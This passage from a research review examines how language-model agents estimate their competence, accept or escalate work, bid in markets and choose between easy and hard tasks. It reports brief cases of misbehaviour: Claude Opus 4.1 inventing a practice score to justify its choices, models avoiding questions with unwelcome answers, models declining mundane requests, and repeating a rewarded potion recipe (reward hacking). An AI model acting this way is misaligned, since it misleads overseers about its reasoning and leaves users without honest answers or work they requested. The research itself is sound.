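Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 fixes the scale, and the other values can then be calculated one at a time. For instance, if a model with no profit or loss so far has a cut-off of 0.8, then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −4. Losing a dollar therefore lowers this model's utility four times as much as gaining one raises it. For a risk-neutral model, which would have a cut-off of 0.5, the two changes would be the same size.

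All the models appeared risk-averse at every level of wealth, though most were less so after losing more than $2. Risk aversion would explain why Sonnet 3.5 declined so many more contracts after a small drop in confidence. A risk-averse model needs high confidence to accept a contract, so if many of its estimates are just above that cut-off, a small drop takes them below it.

However, the calculation assumes that a model acts on the probability it states. A risk-neutral model might state 80% but act as if its chance were 50%. It too would start accepting at a stated 80%, and the method would wrongly classify it as risk-averse. This is a version of the problem Manski raised, and asking for probabilities solves it only if the model bases its choices on the probabilities it states.

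The close match between estimates and decisions is also weaker evidence than it looks. The model wrote its estimate immediately before its decision, so it may have made one fit the other. And if a model accepts 95% of contracts, a cut-off of zero will predict 95% of its decisions, even if its estimates are random.

Studies of question answering partly support both readings. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered a question, rated their confidence, and then chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. The ratings were more closely related to that choice than to whether the answer was right. A model's stated confidence may therefore partly indicate whether it is about to go ahead.

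*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's confidence was the best predictor of whether it would abstain from answering, with an effect about ten times as large as that of a question's difficulty or wording. GPT-4o's chance of abstaining rose gradually as its confidence fell.

Barkan and colleagues also kept hidden reasoning switched off in the contract experiment, so the results don't cover models that reason about a job before accepting it, which might behave quite differently. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with tasks too long for a model to finish in its reasoning.

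### When failure costs more

The stakes in the contract experiment were always a dollar each way, so a model could do reasonably well with one fixed cut-off. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the stakes. A correct answer scored 1 point, abstaining scored 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. Under the acceptance rule, a model should answer when its confidence is above 9% at the lowest penalty and above 99% at the highest.

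The models answered almost every question at every penalty, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that they usually got wrong. Their stated confidence also changed little, as it should, because a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. With penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's confidence averaged 67%, and only 26% of its decisions followed the rule, given its stated confidence.

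The researchers then applied the rule for the models, abstaining whenever the stated confidence was too low. All ten models scored better on the exam. GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. The researchers conclude that the models' confidence contains useful information that the models fail to use. But abstaining on every question would have scored 0, which is better than any of the ten achieved even with the rule, so much of the improvement could come from answering fewer questions.

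These results are compatible with the contract experiment. A model could consistently go ahead when its confidence is above some threshold, but never adjust that threshold when the stakes change. A model may also decline more readily as a contractor than when answering exam questions, where Wang, Zhou and colleagues suspect a strong built-in tendency to answer.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how cautious models are when they are told nothing about costs. Eight models made predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, then chose whether to act on each prediction or escalate it to a person. The researchers told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, so that they could vary how likely a prediction seemed to be right without relying on the model's own estimate of its ability.

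Every model escalated less often as the stated accuracy rose, but the accuracy at which they escalated half the time varied widely. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B, the fitted value was above 100%, so it would usually escalate even if its prediction were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted this threshold.

The researchers also removed the note and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by comparing how often it escalated with and without the note. Mixtral 8x7B behaved as if it were right 97% of the time, far more than it was, yet it was among the readiest to escalate at any given accuracy. An agent that declines a lot of work may therefore still overestimate its ability. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its true 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. It was as much as 38 percentage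 points too low on some loan decisions and 27 points too high on some judgements of toxic comments.

In a further test, the prompt stated that a wrong decision cost four times as much as escalating. If escalating costs 1 and an error costs 4, acting is better when 4(1 − p) < 1, so the model should act when its chance of being right is above 75%. The table gives the share of decisions that followed this rule for the two models the researchers tested:

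| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No stated costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Stated costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen made use of the costs only when it could reason about them first. This gives some reason to expect that the contract experiment would have come out differently with reasoning switched on. In this test, though, the note supplied the chance of success, so reasoning may help a model weigh the odds without helping it judge its own ability. (Training can teach models the rule more reliably, as the section on teaching agents describes.)

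### Answering a question or handing it over

Work that one agent declines often goes to another, and then the right decision depends on how good the other agent is. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a report posted on LessWrong, tests this with the Delegate Game. A model sees a question and can answer it or hand it to a teammate, whose results on a practice round it has already seen. The model's goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible, so if it has a chance p of answering correctly and the teammate's accuracy is t, it should answer when p > t.

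The game measures a model's choices without requiring it to estimate its confidence. The experimenters checked whether the model kept the right questions by comparing its choices with its results on the same questions in an earlier test.

On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, eight of 11 models scored higher in the game than when they had to answer every question. Only two did so on SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers. The format seems to explain much of the gap. Several models that had failed on SimpleQA succeeded when its questions were made multiple-choice, and most did worse on GPQA when the answer options were removed. The poor results on SimpleQA arose partly because GPT-4o kept too many questions and Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet gave too many away.

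In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) ran the game with 17 models and four sets of questions. Many models tended to keep the questions they had previously answered correctly, even after he controlled for clues such as topic and length. The correlation was weak, at most 0.3. It probably understates the models' self-knowledge somewhat. The models changed their answers on nearly 30% of the questions they kept, so the earlier test was an imperfect measure of what they could do.

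A team does fairly well if the stronger of its two members answers every question. To beat that baseline, the model has to choose well which questions to answer itself. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat it, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Most teams would have done better if the model had ignored its confidence and always used the stronger member.

Some models tended to answer questions themselves, even when they could delegate to a teammate with a perfect record. Nearly every test of an OpenAI model showed this bias, which Ackerman attributes to training. Other models relied on misleading clues. Several delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices by citing its own score on the practice round, although it had never seen that score. It gave the score as 22% in one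 reply and 64% in another, apparently to suit the decision it was about to make.

Ackerman also ran a version without the teammate, in which models could answer or pass. A right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, the same stakes as in the contract experiment. The results were broadly similar, but the models' choices depended more on how hard a question would seem to people in general. This adds to the suspicion that general difficulty partly influenced which contracts models accepted and declined.

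### Bidding for jobs

An agent that bids for work has to turn its confidence into a price. Suppose the client pays b for success and nothing for failure, the attempt costs c either way, and failure brings a penalty F. The agent breaks even when pb = c + (1 − p)F, so its lowest acceptable bid is

b = (c + (1 − p)F) / p.

Solving the acceptance rule for the price instead of the probability gives a bid. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) used this formula to turn six models' forecasts into bids on 93 software bugs. The models estimated their chance of success and their costs, but the formula set the bids, so the experiment measures self-assessment and only simulates choice. Each model bid alone against a hidden maximum price, drawn at random between $0 and $1, and won if its bid was lower. The penalty for failure was $2.

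Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each fixed 80.6% of the bugs, but they would have had very different careers as contractors:

| Model | Average estimate | Break-even bid at that estimate, ignoring token costs | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.9% | $0.15 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | $1.16 | 5.4% |

GPT-5.2's average estimate of its chance of fixing a bug was so low that it would have asked for more than the highest possible price, and it won only the occasional job it was unusually confident about. It earned less than 1 cent per task, but would have earned 38.5 cents if it had known which bugs it could fix. An agent that always estimated its chance at 80.6% would have bid about 48 cents and won roughly half the auctions.

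Gemini made the most money, at 30 cents per task, but this isn't good evidence that overconfidence is profitable. The figure may not include the full $2 penalty for each failure. Gemini failed on about one bug in five, and its forecasts were poor at predicting which ones, so a profit that high seems implausible.

GPT-5.2's underconfidence is surprising because, in Kaddour and colleagues' study of harder tasks, the related GPT-5.2-Codex gave itself a 70% chance of fixing bugs that it fixed 35% of the time. The two studies used different prompts, but together they suggest that the estimates vary much less than the difficulty of the work. The question may also have misled GPT-5.2, because it was about completing the task "in one attempt", while the agents in the actual runs could test and revise their code.

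Other designs adjust the agents' confidence before the auction. To assign the parts of a job to different agents, *Agora* (2026) calibrates each agent's confidence, raises it to a power no greater than 1, and subtracts a penalty for price and delay. The power makes the difference between 50% and 60% matter more than the difference between 95% and 99%. A cheap agent can then win the work unless an expensive one is considerably more likely to succeed.

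*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulates a market in which the models make the decisions themselves. In each of 100 rounds, an agent either bids on jobs of its choice, at prices it sets, or trains in one skill instead. Clients choose agents by price and public reputation. Nobody sees an agent's true skill, including the agent, which has to infer it from its reputation and from the jobs it wins and loses.

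The eight models followed different strategies. GPT-OSS-120B won 93% of its bids and took the largest share of the market, 15%. Its winning bids averaged 55% of the client's budget. Gemini 2.5 Flash spent 13% of rounds training and took 11% of the market. Llama 4 Maverick never trained, won 19% of its bids, and did worse than two simple rules included for comparison.

Agents that reasoned about the gap between their reputation and their real competitiveness tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.74). An agent might note that it had lost three bids in a row despite a good rating, and conclude that it was weaker than the rating suggested. To test whether this reasoning caused the higher earnings, Chiu and colleagues ran agents with and without a prompt that asked for it. The prompt raised their average market share from 10.2% to 14.8%. Prompts to think about rivals or to plan ahead each raised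 it by about 3 points.

In the main experiments, an agent's "skill" is a number in the simulation that rises with training and is unrelated to what the model can do. The agents were therefore learning about a hidden quantity from feedback, as they might learn about a rival, and not judging their own ability to do the work. Most experiments also paid a flat fee, so poor work hurt an agent's reputation but not its immediate income. Under the acceptance rule, an agent that considers only the current round should then take any job it can get. When the researchers tied pay to work quality, agents generally spent more rounds training.

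## Do agents prefer easy work when offered a choice?

Language models don't seem to have a general preference for easy work. When they can choose, they tend to avoid long, repetitive tasks, and this tendency is stronger in more capable models. But Claude models tend to choose difficult tasks over simple ones. "Easy" can mean short, simple, familiar or likely to succeed, and an agent could seek one of these while avoiding another. Nearly all the evidence in this section measures what models chose or what they said they liked. Only one study, from 2024, also asked models to rate their own competence.

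### Choosing between a short and a long list

In Wang and colleagues' experiment with short and doubled tasks, the model chose on each trial between two lists for the same kind of work, one twice as long as the other. Three of the six kinds of work were tedious: converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically, and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors, and joke expansions of acronyms.

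Most pairs of lists ranged in size from 5 and 10 items to 80 and 160. Metaphors take more writing, so those lists were shorter, ranging from 1 and 2 items to 16 and 32. With 30 trials at each of five sizes, every model made 900 choices.

To compare the two kinds of work at the same output length, the researchers fitted a curve for each task type:

P(short) = σ(a + b log₂ T).

Here T is the average number of tokens the shorter version took, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The parameter b sets how much the preference for the shorter version changes each time the length doubles. The researchers averaged each curve over the range of lengths the model usually produced, then subtracted the creative average from the tedious average to get the tedium gap.

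Invented numbers show how the calculation works:

| Length of the shorter version | Chose it (tedious) | Chose it (creative) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 55% | 45% |
| 200 tokens | 65% | 50% |
| 400 tokens | 75% | 55% |
| *Average* | *65%* | *50%* |

This model's tedium gap is 15 percentage points. A model that only avoided length would have a gap of zero.

Most models chose the short version more often when the work was tedious, and this difference tended to be larger in models that scored higher on a general index of capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before replying. It was 0.58 among the nine that didn't reason, which could be chance in such a small group (p = 0.10). When the researchers replaced the index with six other measures, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.90 for the reasoning models and from 0.32 to 0.78 for the others. The relationship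 seems fairly reliably positive, but its strength is uncertain.

The gap grew for different reasons in the two groups. Among models without reasoning, it grew mainly because more capable models chose the short version of tedious tasks more often. More capable reasoning models did this too, but they also chose the longer version of creative tasks more often, so a preference for using fewer tokens can't explain their behavior.

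Wang and colleagues call tedium aversion "emergent", meaning that training objectives don't easily explain it. Developers reward models for doing dull work well, and customers pay for it. Models may have picked up the aversion by imitation, since the text they learn from includes many complaints about dull work. The researchers had no access to models from before the final stages of training, so they couldn't test where the tendency began.

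### Other reasons to choose the short list

The experiment varied the length of a list but didn't control the chance of getting it right. If a model gets each item right with probability q, and its errors are independent, the chance of a perfect list of n items is qⁿ:

| Accuracy per item | 80 items all correct | 160 items all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 45% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 92% | 85% |

Since a list of metaphors offers few clear errors to avoid, expected mistakes could produce a tedium gap on their own.

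If this explanation were right, the weakest models should have the largest gaps, because they make the most mistakes. The opposite happened in the experiment. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a weak model may underestimate how often it is wrong. Among the Claude models that Barkan and colleagues tested on short coding problems, the more capable ones were less overconfident. If stronger models generally estimate their own error rates more accurately, they would have more reason to avoid long lists. Asking each model to estimate how many items it would get right would have helped to settle this.

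The number of items is another complication. A temperature takes only a few tokens to write, while a crossword clue takes perhaps a dozen. At the same output length, then, a tedious list probably has several times as many items as a creative one. A model that avoided long lists of any kind would show a tedium gap as well. (The length also includes any reasoning before the answer, which could narrow or widen the difference for reasoning models.)

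The study has no human baseline either. People given the same choices might show a larger gap than any of the models, so the results can't establish that models are unusually averse to tedium.

Sometimes the order of the options affects a model's choice more than the work itself. In a separate experiment, models chose between two professional tasks, and Llama 3.3 70B favored whichever came first by odds of about 257 to 1. On average, order effects were much larger in models without reasoning than in models with it. Wang and colleagues randomized the order and estimated its effect separately, but nobody makes that correction when an agent works through a list of bugs. An agent that keeps taking the bug at the top may seem to prefer whatever kind of bug is listed first.

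### Choosing questions and jobs

In one experiment from the same study, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, but the researchers added 20 "leisure" questions. To make these, they let models write about any topic, then used a language model to compose questions that would elicit similar essays. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to any category of Quora questions.

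This could be a preference for easy work, since the questions call for what the models already produce unprompted, usually an abstract reflection with no wrong answer. It could equally be a preference for the subject matter, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

Models also avoided questions when the honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers expressed this as an Elo rating, the system used in chess, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning. A high risk of an unwelcome answer lowered a question's rating by 310 points, which gives it about a 14% chance of being picked over an otherwise similar question. Wang and colleagues describe this as a hidden form of sycophancy, in which a model avoids the question instead of flattering the asker. Such questions may be awkward to answer well without being intellectually demanding.

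To test how models choose between jobs, the researchers used GDPval, a set of professional tasks compiled by OpenAI. Models preferred professional, scientific and technical work most and real estate least. Models with better coding scores tended to have a stronger preference for software development (r = 0.47), which is consistent with models choosing work they are good at. However, coding scores tracked general capability almost exactly in this group, so the pattern may have little to do with coding ability in particular. The researchers cut off each response after 300 tokens, so the experiment can't show whether models did better at the jobs they chose.

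### What models do with free time

Wang and colleagues gave each model 20 free-time sessions of up to ten turns, which the model could end at any point. If capable models were simply averse to effort, they would do little in these sessions, where nobody asked them for anything.

More capable models made more tool calls per session (r = 0.65), used more of their turns (r = 0.66) and covered more topics (r = 0.56). Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models also tended to write longer essays when they could write about anything, but not longer answers to the Quora questions.

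These results make a general aversion to effort unlikely, but they don't show that capable models seek out difficulty. Some of the weakest models became confused by the tools and quit early, so part of the trend reflects the ability to keep a session going. A busy session can also consist of easy work. Drawing the Mandelbrot set, for example, is a standard programming exercise that a strong coding model would almost certainly complete.

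### Choosing between simple and difficult tasks

Anthropic has compared its models' choices with ratings of task difficulty. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report published with the model in April, describes choices among 3,600 tasks written by a language model. Most were based on what people ask Claude to do. Another 430 covered unusual cases, including harmful requests and tasks that let the model pick its own topic. Models saw two tasks at a time and completed the one they preferred. Anthropic turned the choices into Elo ratings.

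Another language model scored each task on seven dimensions, including difficulty, which ran from 0 (such as a one-word answer) to 10 (research-level work). Difficulty, helpfulness and harmlessness were the three strongest predictors of a task's rating. Harder tasks had higher ratings, and this relationship appeared to strengthen as models became more capable.

Mythos Preview's choices had the highest correlation with difficulty of any model tested. It was also the only model with a statistically significant positive correlation between its choices and agency, roughly how much freedom a task offers.

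Difficulty scores correlated strongly with scores for complexity (r = 0.83) and novelty (r = 0.76), so Anthropic interprets the result as a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones. Follow-up tests support this interpretation. Inventing a language was among the model's favorite tasks, and it liked inventing a system of music, mathematics or ecology just as much. It liked the language task much less when the researchers reduced it to writing a simple vocabulary list. An internal feature of the model that activates on intellectual tasks with several parts also correlated with the ratings, at 0.47.

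Usefulness doesn't explain the choices well. When Mythos Preview was prompted to pick the most helpful task, the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.48 with its preference ranking. In one case, it chose to develop an immersive art experience about an animal's senses over designing a cheap water filter, though it acknowledged that the filter was more useful.

Preferring tasks with high difficulty scores doesn't show that a model is willing to risk failure, because a language model assigned the scores by reading each task, not by measuring how often the tested models succeeded. Two of Mythos Preview's highest-rated tasks were explaining an old dog's blood results to its worried owner and looking for a way around a missed loan deadline. Such requests matter a great deal to the person asking, but a capable model can usually give a reasonable answer.

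Favorites also varied between models. The 20 tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, rated highest included debugging and mathematical proofs, where an answer can be plainly wrong. Mythos Preview's top 20 leaned toward ethical dilemmas, introspection and imaginary worlds. So the model with the strongest preference for "difficult" tasks had favorites that were generally harder to fail. This comparison covers only each model's top 20, and the overall correlation could have a different cause.

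The correlation could even rise with capability because models choose by their own ability. Mythos Preview might expect to manage a research-level task that Haiku 4.5 would expect to fail. If both models avoided tasks they expected to fail, the stronger one would avoid fewer of the difficult ones. Anthropic didn't ask the models to estimate their chances of success, so its data can't distinguish this explanation from a growing preference for novelty. The experiment also set no penalty for failure, and under the acceptance rule in the previous section, an agent that loses nothing by failing has no reason to turn down a hard task.

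Anthropic began reporting task preferences in its Claude 4 system card in 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of a single later model, reported that preferences had shifted again, with the new model expressing a preference for more creative and narrative tasks than Opus 4.8. This fits Mythos Preview's preference for imaginary worlds, but creative tasks can be easy or hard, so the shift doesn't show that the preference for difficult tasks kept growing.

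### When stated preferences and choices disagree

The Mythos Preview card also includes findings that seem to contradict Anthropic's own. Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, assessed two versions of the model from partway through its training. The model was fairly consistent about which tasks it said it preferred, but among harmless tasks, its statements only weakly predicted its choices. It tended to say it preferred complex tasks to simple ones and creative tasks to concrete ones, yet it didn't choose the complex or creative tasks more often.

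Eleos found only that Mythos Preview's stated preference for complexity was missing from its choices, not that the model prefers simple tasks. It describes the mismatch as weak but reliable. Anthropic, however, found that the model's choices did favor difficulty, which was closely related to complexity in Anthropic's data.

One possible reason is that the model changed during training, since Anthropic generally tested the final version. Another is the mix of tasks, since Anthropic's set included harmful requests, which its models strongly avoided. If these were easier than average, avoiding them would produce a positive correlation between preference and difficulty even in a model that ignored difficulty when choosing between harmless tasks. But Anthropic's experiments with invented languages involved only harmless tasks and still found a preference for complexity, so the mix of tasks probably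 isn't the whole explanation.

The same consideration may resolve a second apparent conflict. Anthropic repeated its test with several other wordings, one of which didn't require the model to complete the task it chose. Apart from the prompt about helpfulness, the rankings agreed well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.89, which suggests that having to do the work made little difference. But if a model always ranks harmful tasks last, its overall rankings will be similar even if its order for the harmless ones changes a good deal. Eleos looked at harmless tasks separately, so its results are better evidence of how an agent would choose among ordinary jobs.

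Observing an agent's choices is more useful to its designers than asking what it likes, because an agent that says it enjoys complex problems may still not choose them.

### Separating difficulty, length and tedium

The experiments on short lists and difficult tasks don't really conflict, because they tested different properties. A few examples show how these can come apart:

| Task | Long? | Repetitive? | Complex? | Clear right answer? |
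|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert 160 temperatures | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Write 32 metaphors | Yes | Somewhat | No | No |
| Invent a language | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fix a subtle bug with one changed line | Short answer | No | Yes | Yes |

A model could avoid the temperatures and choose the language without contradiction, since both choices would fit an aversion to repetition. They would also fit a tendency to avoid tasks where mistakes are obvious, and neither experiment rules out that explanation.

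The subtle bug is the most relevant case for coding agents, and the two explanations lead to different predictions about it. A model that avoids obvious failure has a reason to avoid working on the bug, but a model averse to repetition does not. Lin's agents at Cursor avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, as a model that avoids obvious failure would. But they shared a codebase, where a bold change could disrupt other agents' work, so they may have been cautious for that reason instead.

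A more direct test could reuse the Python problems that Barkan and colleagues sorted into those every model solved and those every model failed. An experimenter could offer one of each, with similar prompts and the same payment for success, and ask for an estimate on both before the model chose. If it took the problem it rated as easier, its choice would fit its self-assessment. If it regularly took the other one, something besides expected success would have to explain why. (Experiments with a learning game come closer to this, since they let models set their own level of difficulty. The next section covers them.)

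### Interest and self-rated competence

An early study asked models about both interest and ability, but didn't let them choose any work. Hua, Cheng and Zhu (2024), in *The Career Interests of Large Language Models*, gave four models a questionnaire that the US Department of Labor uses for career guidance. The four were GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two Chinese models, ERNIE 3.5 and Spark 3.5. The models rated how much they would like each of 60 work tasks, such as building kitchen cabinets, and separately rated their competence at each task.

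The models' ratings of their interests and abilities were almost unrelated (correlation −0.06, not statistically significant). The models reported strong interest in artistic work but rated it among their weakest areas. They rated "conventional" work, which covers orderly, routine tasks, as their best or second-best area but reported comparatively little interest in it. Human experts' ratings of what the models could do correlated weakly with the models' ratings of their own ability (0.22) and did not correlate with their interests.

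The low correlation between interest and competence may come from comparing an imaginary person's tastes with a model's abilities. For the interest ratings, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a human. For competence, it asked about the model's own knowledge, skills and physical abilities. A model could rate building cabinets as interesting because a person might enjoy it, but rate its own competence low because it can't hold a saw. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that an agent choosing by interest would often choose work it believed it was bad at.

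In Nahum and colleagues' later study, the "want" and "able" factors were clearly correlated, which gives this interpretation some support. The comparison is rough because those ratings covered different questions and tasks, but wanting and feeling able can evidently be related in a language model. Both studies used models that are now old and relied on the models' statements, which Eleos found to be a poor guide to choices.

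Task choices can also change without much change in ability. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained four copies of Qwen3-32B, each on a different set of invented documents about the people who use AI. Depending on the set, these users mostly wanted to exploit others, help others, advance themselves honestly, or just finish a task. The four copies performed about equally well on benchmarks.

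The researchers then used the same kind of forced choice as Wang and colleagues, with tasks that would benefit the user, a third party, the model itself or nobody. The original model clearly preferred helping the user to helping a third party, with a score of 1.57, but this preference almost disappeared in the copy trained on text about exploitative users, which scored 0.15. The pattern was less clear in a second model, OLMo. Kumar and colleagues didn't vary difficulty, but their result is a reason to be cautious about inferring a model's estimate of its own ability from its choices, since such training can change which tasks a model chooses even if it remains just as able to do them.

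### Whether preferences affect effort

Most agents can't choose all their work, so it matters whether they try less hard at tasks they would have avoided. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility, citing work by Slama and colleagues (2026) on when models' preferences predict their later behavior. If so, a coding agent might write excellent features and careless documentation, and its employer could mistake the carelessness for a lack of ability.

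There is little evidence that models' preferences affect their effort. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences as an incentive to perform better and found no reliable effect. This is somewhat reassuring, but an incentive can't improve the work of a model that is already doing its best, so the result doesn't rule out that models do worse work on tasks they would rather avoid.

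Preferences seem to matter more when an agent is allowed to leave a task undone. Eleos tested this with "corporate positivity-speak", the relentlessly upbeat style of some business writing. Mythos Preview wrote it without protest when instructed to. When the prompt said that the user didn't care whether the task got done, the model declined many of these requests, though it still accepted other mundane ones.

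An agent's preference for easy work may show only when it can choose from a list of tasks, so a test that assigns one task at a time could miss it. In a setup like Carlini's, where agents pick their own tasks from a large pool, unpopular work could stay undone for a long time without any agent refusing it.

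## Do agents that choose what to learn stay with easy goals?

Some agents stay with easy goals. In a potion-making game, GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B spent most of their time on easy potions and learned few recipes. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose hard potions about as often as people did and learned nearly every recipe. However, the models that stayed with easy potions may have been repeating whatever worked first, rather than choosing potions because they were easy. Several recent systems are designed to leave a goal once they have mastered it.

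The potion game measures only what the models choose, because nobody asked them how likely they thought they were to succeed. The other systems in this section use estimates or measurements of success, but their designers wrote the formulas that turn those numbers into goals or rewards.

### The potion game

Molinaro and colleagues used a game with six potions, four easy ones that need two ingredients and two hard ones that need four. Players choose from four ingredients and can use each only once per attempt. The order matters, so an easy potion has 4 × 3 = 12 possible recipes and a hard one has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. Players can see how many ingredients each potion needs, but have to find the recipe by trial and error.

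The game starts with two compulsory attempts at every potion. In each of the next 144 rounds, the player chooses any potion, guesses its recipe, and finds out whether the guess was right. The game ends with a surprise test, with four attempts at each potion and no feedback. A player who found one recipe and repeated it 144 times would have a perfect record until the test but would know only one of the six recipes.

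The human results come from an earlier study, *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024). Its 175 participants were university students who received nothing extra for learning recipes. Molinaro and colleagues turned the game into text and ran it 50 times with each of five models, including Centaur, which was trained on data from psychology experiments to behave like the participants in those experiments.

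| Player | Chose an easy potion | Repeated the last potion | Correct during free choice | Correct in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 88% | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur | 63% | 35% | 26% | 17% |
| *Random choices and guesses* | *67%* | *17%* | *7%* | *7%* |

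People leaned slightly toward hard potions, choosing each hard one in about 19% of rounds and each easy one in about 15%. Easy potions made up 61% of their choices, but four of the six potions are easy, so a player choosing at random would pick them 67% of the time. GPT-5 and Qwen3 chose easy potions much more often than that.

GPT-5 did much better than people during free choice and much worse in the test, where it scored 22%. A player who knew one easy recipe and guessed the others would average the same score, (1 + 3/12 + 2/24) / 6 = 22%, so GPT-5 seems to have learned a single recipe in a typical run. People's scores rose from 40% during free choice to 64% in the test, because they had spent many of their free rounds failing at potions they didn't yet know how to make.

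Molinaro and colleagues call the pattern in GPT-5 and Qwen3 reward hacking, meaning that the models exploited a known solution to keep getting positive feedback. That label is debatable, because the prompt explained how to make potions but never asked the model to learn all the recipes, and repeating a recipe that works is a sensible way to make potions. Still, the results show that these models didn't explore much without being told to, while most of the students did.

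A few students also played like GPT-5. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by their behavior. The largest group, of 75 people, got 59% of their recipes right during free choice and 86% in the test. Another group, of only eight people, kept returning to a few potions they could make, and their scores fell from 67% to 46%. A third group, of 39 people, favored the easy potions but switched often and learned little, scoring 18% during free choice and 27% in the test. The averages for people therefore combine very different results, whereas separate runs of the same model tended to be more alike.

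### Easy potions or the first success?

In about half of its runs, GPT-5 made no mistakes in the 144 free rounds, so it must have found a recipe during the compulsory attempts and then kept using it. A recipe found by luck is more likely to be an easy one. Two different guesses have a 2 in 12 chance of including the recipe for an easy potion and a 2 in 24 chance for a hard one. On average, a player would find 4 × 2/12 = 0.67 recipes by luck across the four easy potions and 2 × 2/24 = 0.17 across the two hard ones.

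About 80% of the recipes a player finds this way will therefore be easy. A model that repeated its first successful recipe would choose easy potions about 80% of the time, even if it ignored difficulty. GPT-5 chose them 93% of the time, so it may also have had some preference for easy potions, but the habit of repeating a success could explain much of the difference from random choice.

This habit also seems to conflict with the aversion to tedium that Wang and colleagues found in capable models, since making the same potion more than a hundred times is repetitive work. However, each round took only a few words, and GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning.

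Sonnet 4.5 chose easy potions about as often as people did, but for a different reason. In every run, it chose the first potion on the list most often. It repeated its previous choice in 93% of rounds, so most runs consisted almost entirely of easy potions or almost entirely of hard ones. The order of the potions varied, and an easy one would be first about two times in three by chance. The model's average of 62% easy choices therefore reflects the order of the list more than its attitude to difficulty. It kept choosing the first potion even though it was failing at it, and its guesses overall were no better than chance.

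A second game helps separate persistence from a preference for easy goals. Molinaro and colleagues asked the models to fill fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish. Each net could hold only one kind of animal, so switching meant losing the catch so far. The number of animals available changed from round to round, and sometimes a player would do better to abandon a partly filled net. None of the animals was harder to catch than the others, so a player who stayed with one kind too long wasn't choosing the easy option.

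People tended to keep filling a net for too long. The researchers measured this by how much better the alternative had to be before a player was equally likely to stay or switch, with 0 as the ideal. People averaged 3.2 and GPT-5 averaged 4.6. Gemini and Qwen3 were similar to people, at 2.5 and 2.7. Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, once in each. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, which stayed longest with a net, had also repeated their potions in 93% of rounds. This supports the idea that persistence caused some of the behavior in the potion game. Qwen3 fits this explanation less well, since it repeated potions just as often but was no more persistent than people with the nets.

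### Reasoning, personas and a newer model

GPT-5 was using minimal reasoning, so it might have explored more if it had reasoned more about each choice. Molinaro and colleagues tested this by asking three of the models to reason for up to 100 words before answering. In another version, they described the original participants and told the models to act like them.

| Model | Measure | Standard prompt | With reasoning | As a student |
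|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Chose an easy potion | 62% | 58% | 55% |
| | Correct in the test | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | Chose an easy potion | 93% | 88% | 92% |
| | Correct in the test | 22% | 32% | 23% |
| Qwen3 32B | Chose an easy potion | 88% | 85% | 87% |
| | Correct in the test | 19% | 38% | 20% |

Neither change had much effect on how often the models chose easy potions. With reasoning, Qwen3's share of repeated potions fell from 94% to 69% and its test score doubled, but the score was still far below the human average. GPT-5 became more repetitive with reasoning, choosing the same potion again in 98% of rounds and getting 99% of its recipes right. Reasoning seems to have helped it succeed at the potion it had settled on, without leading it to try many others.

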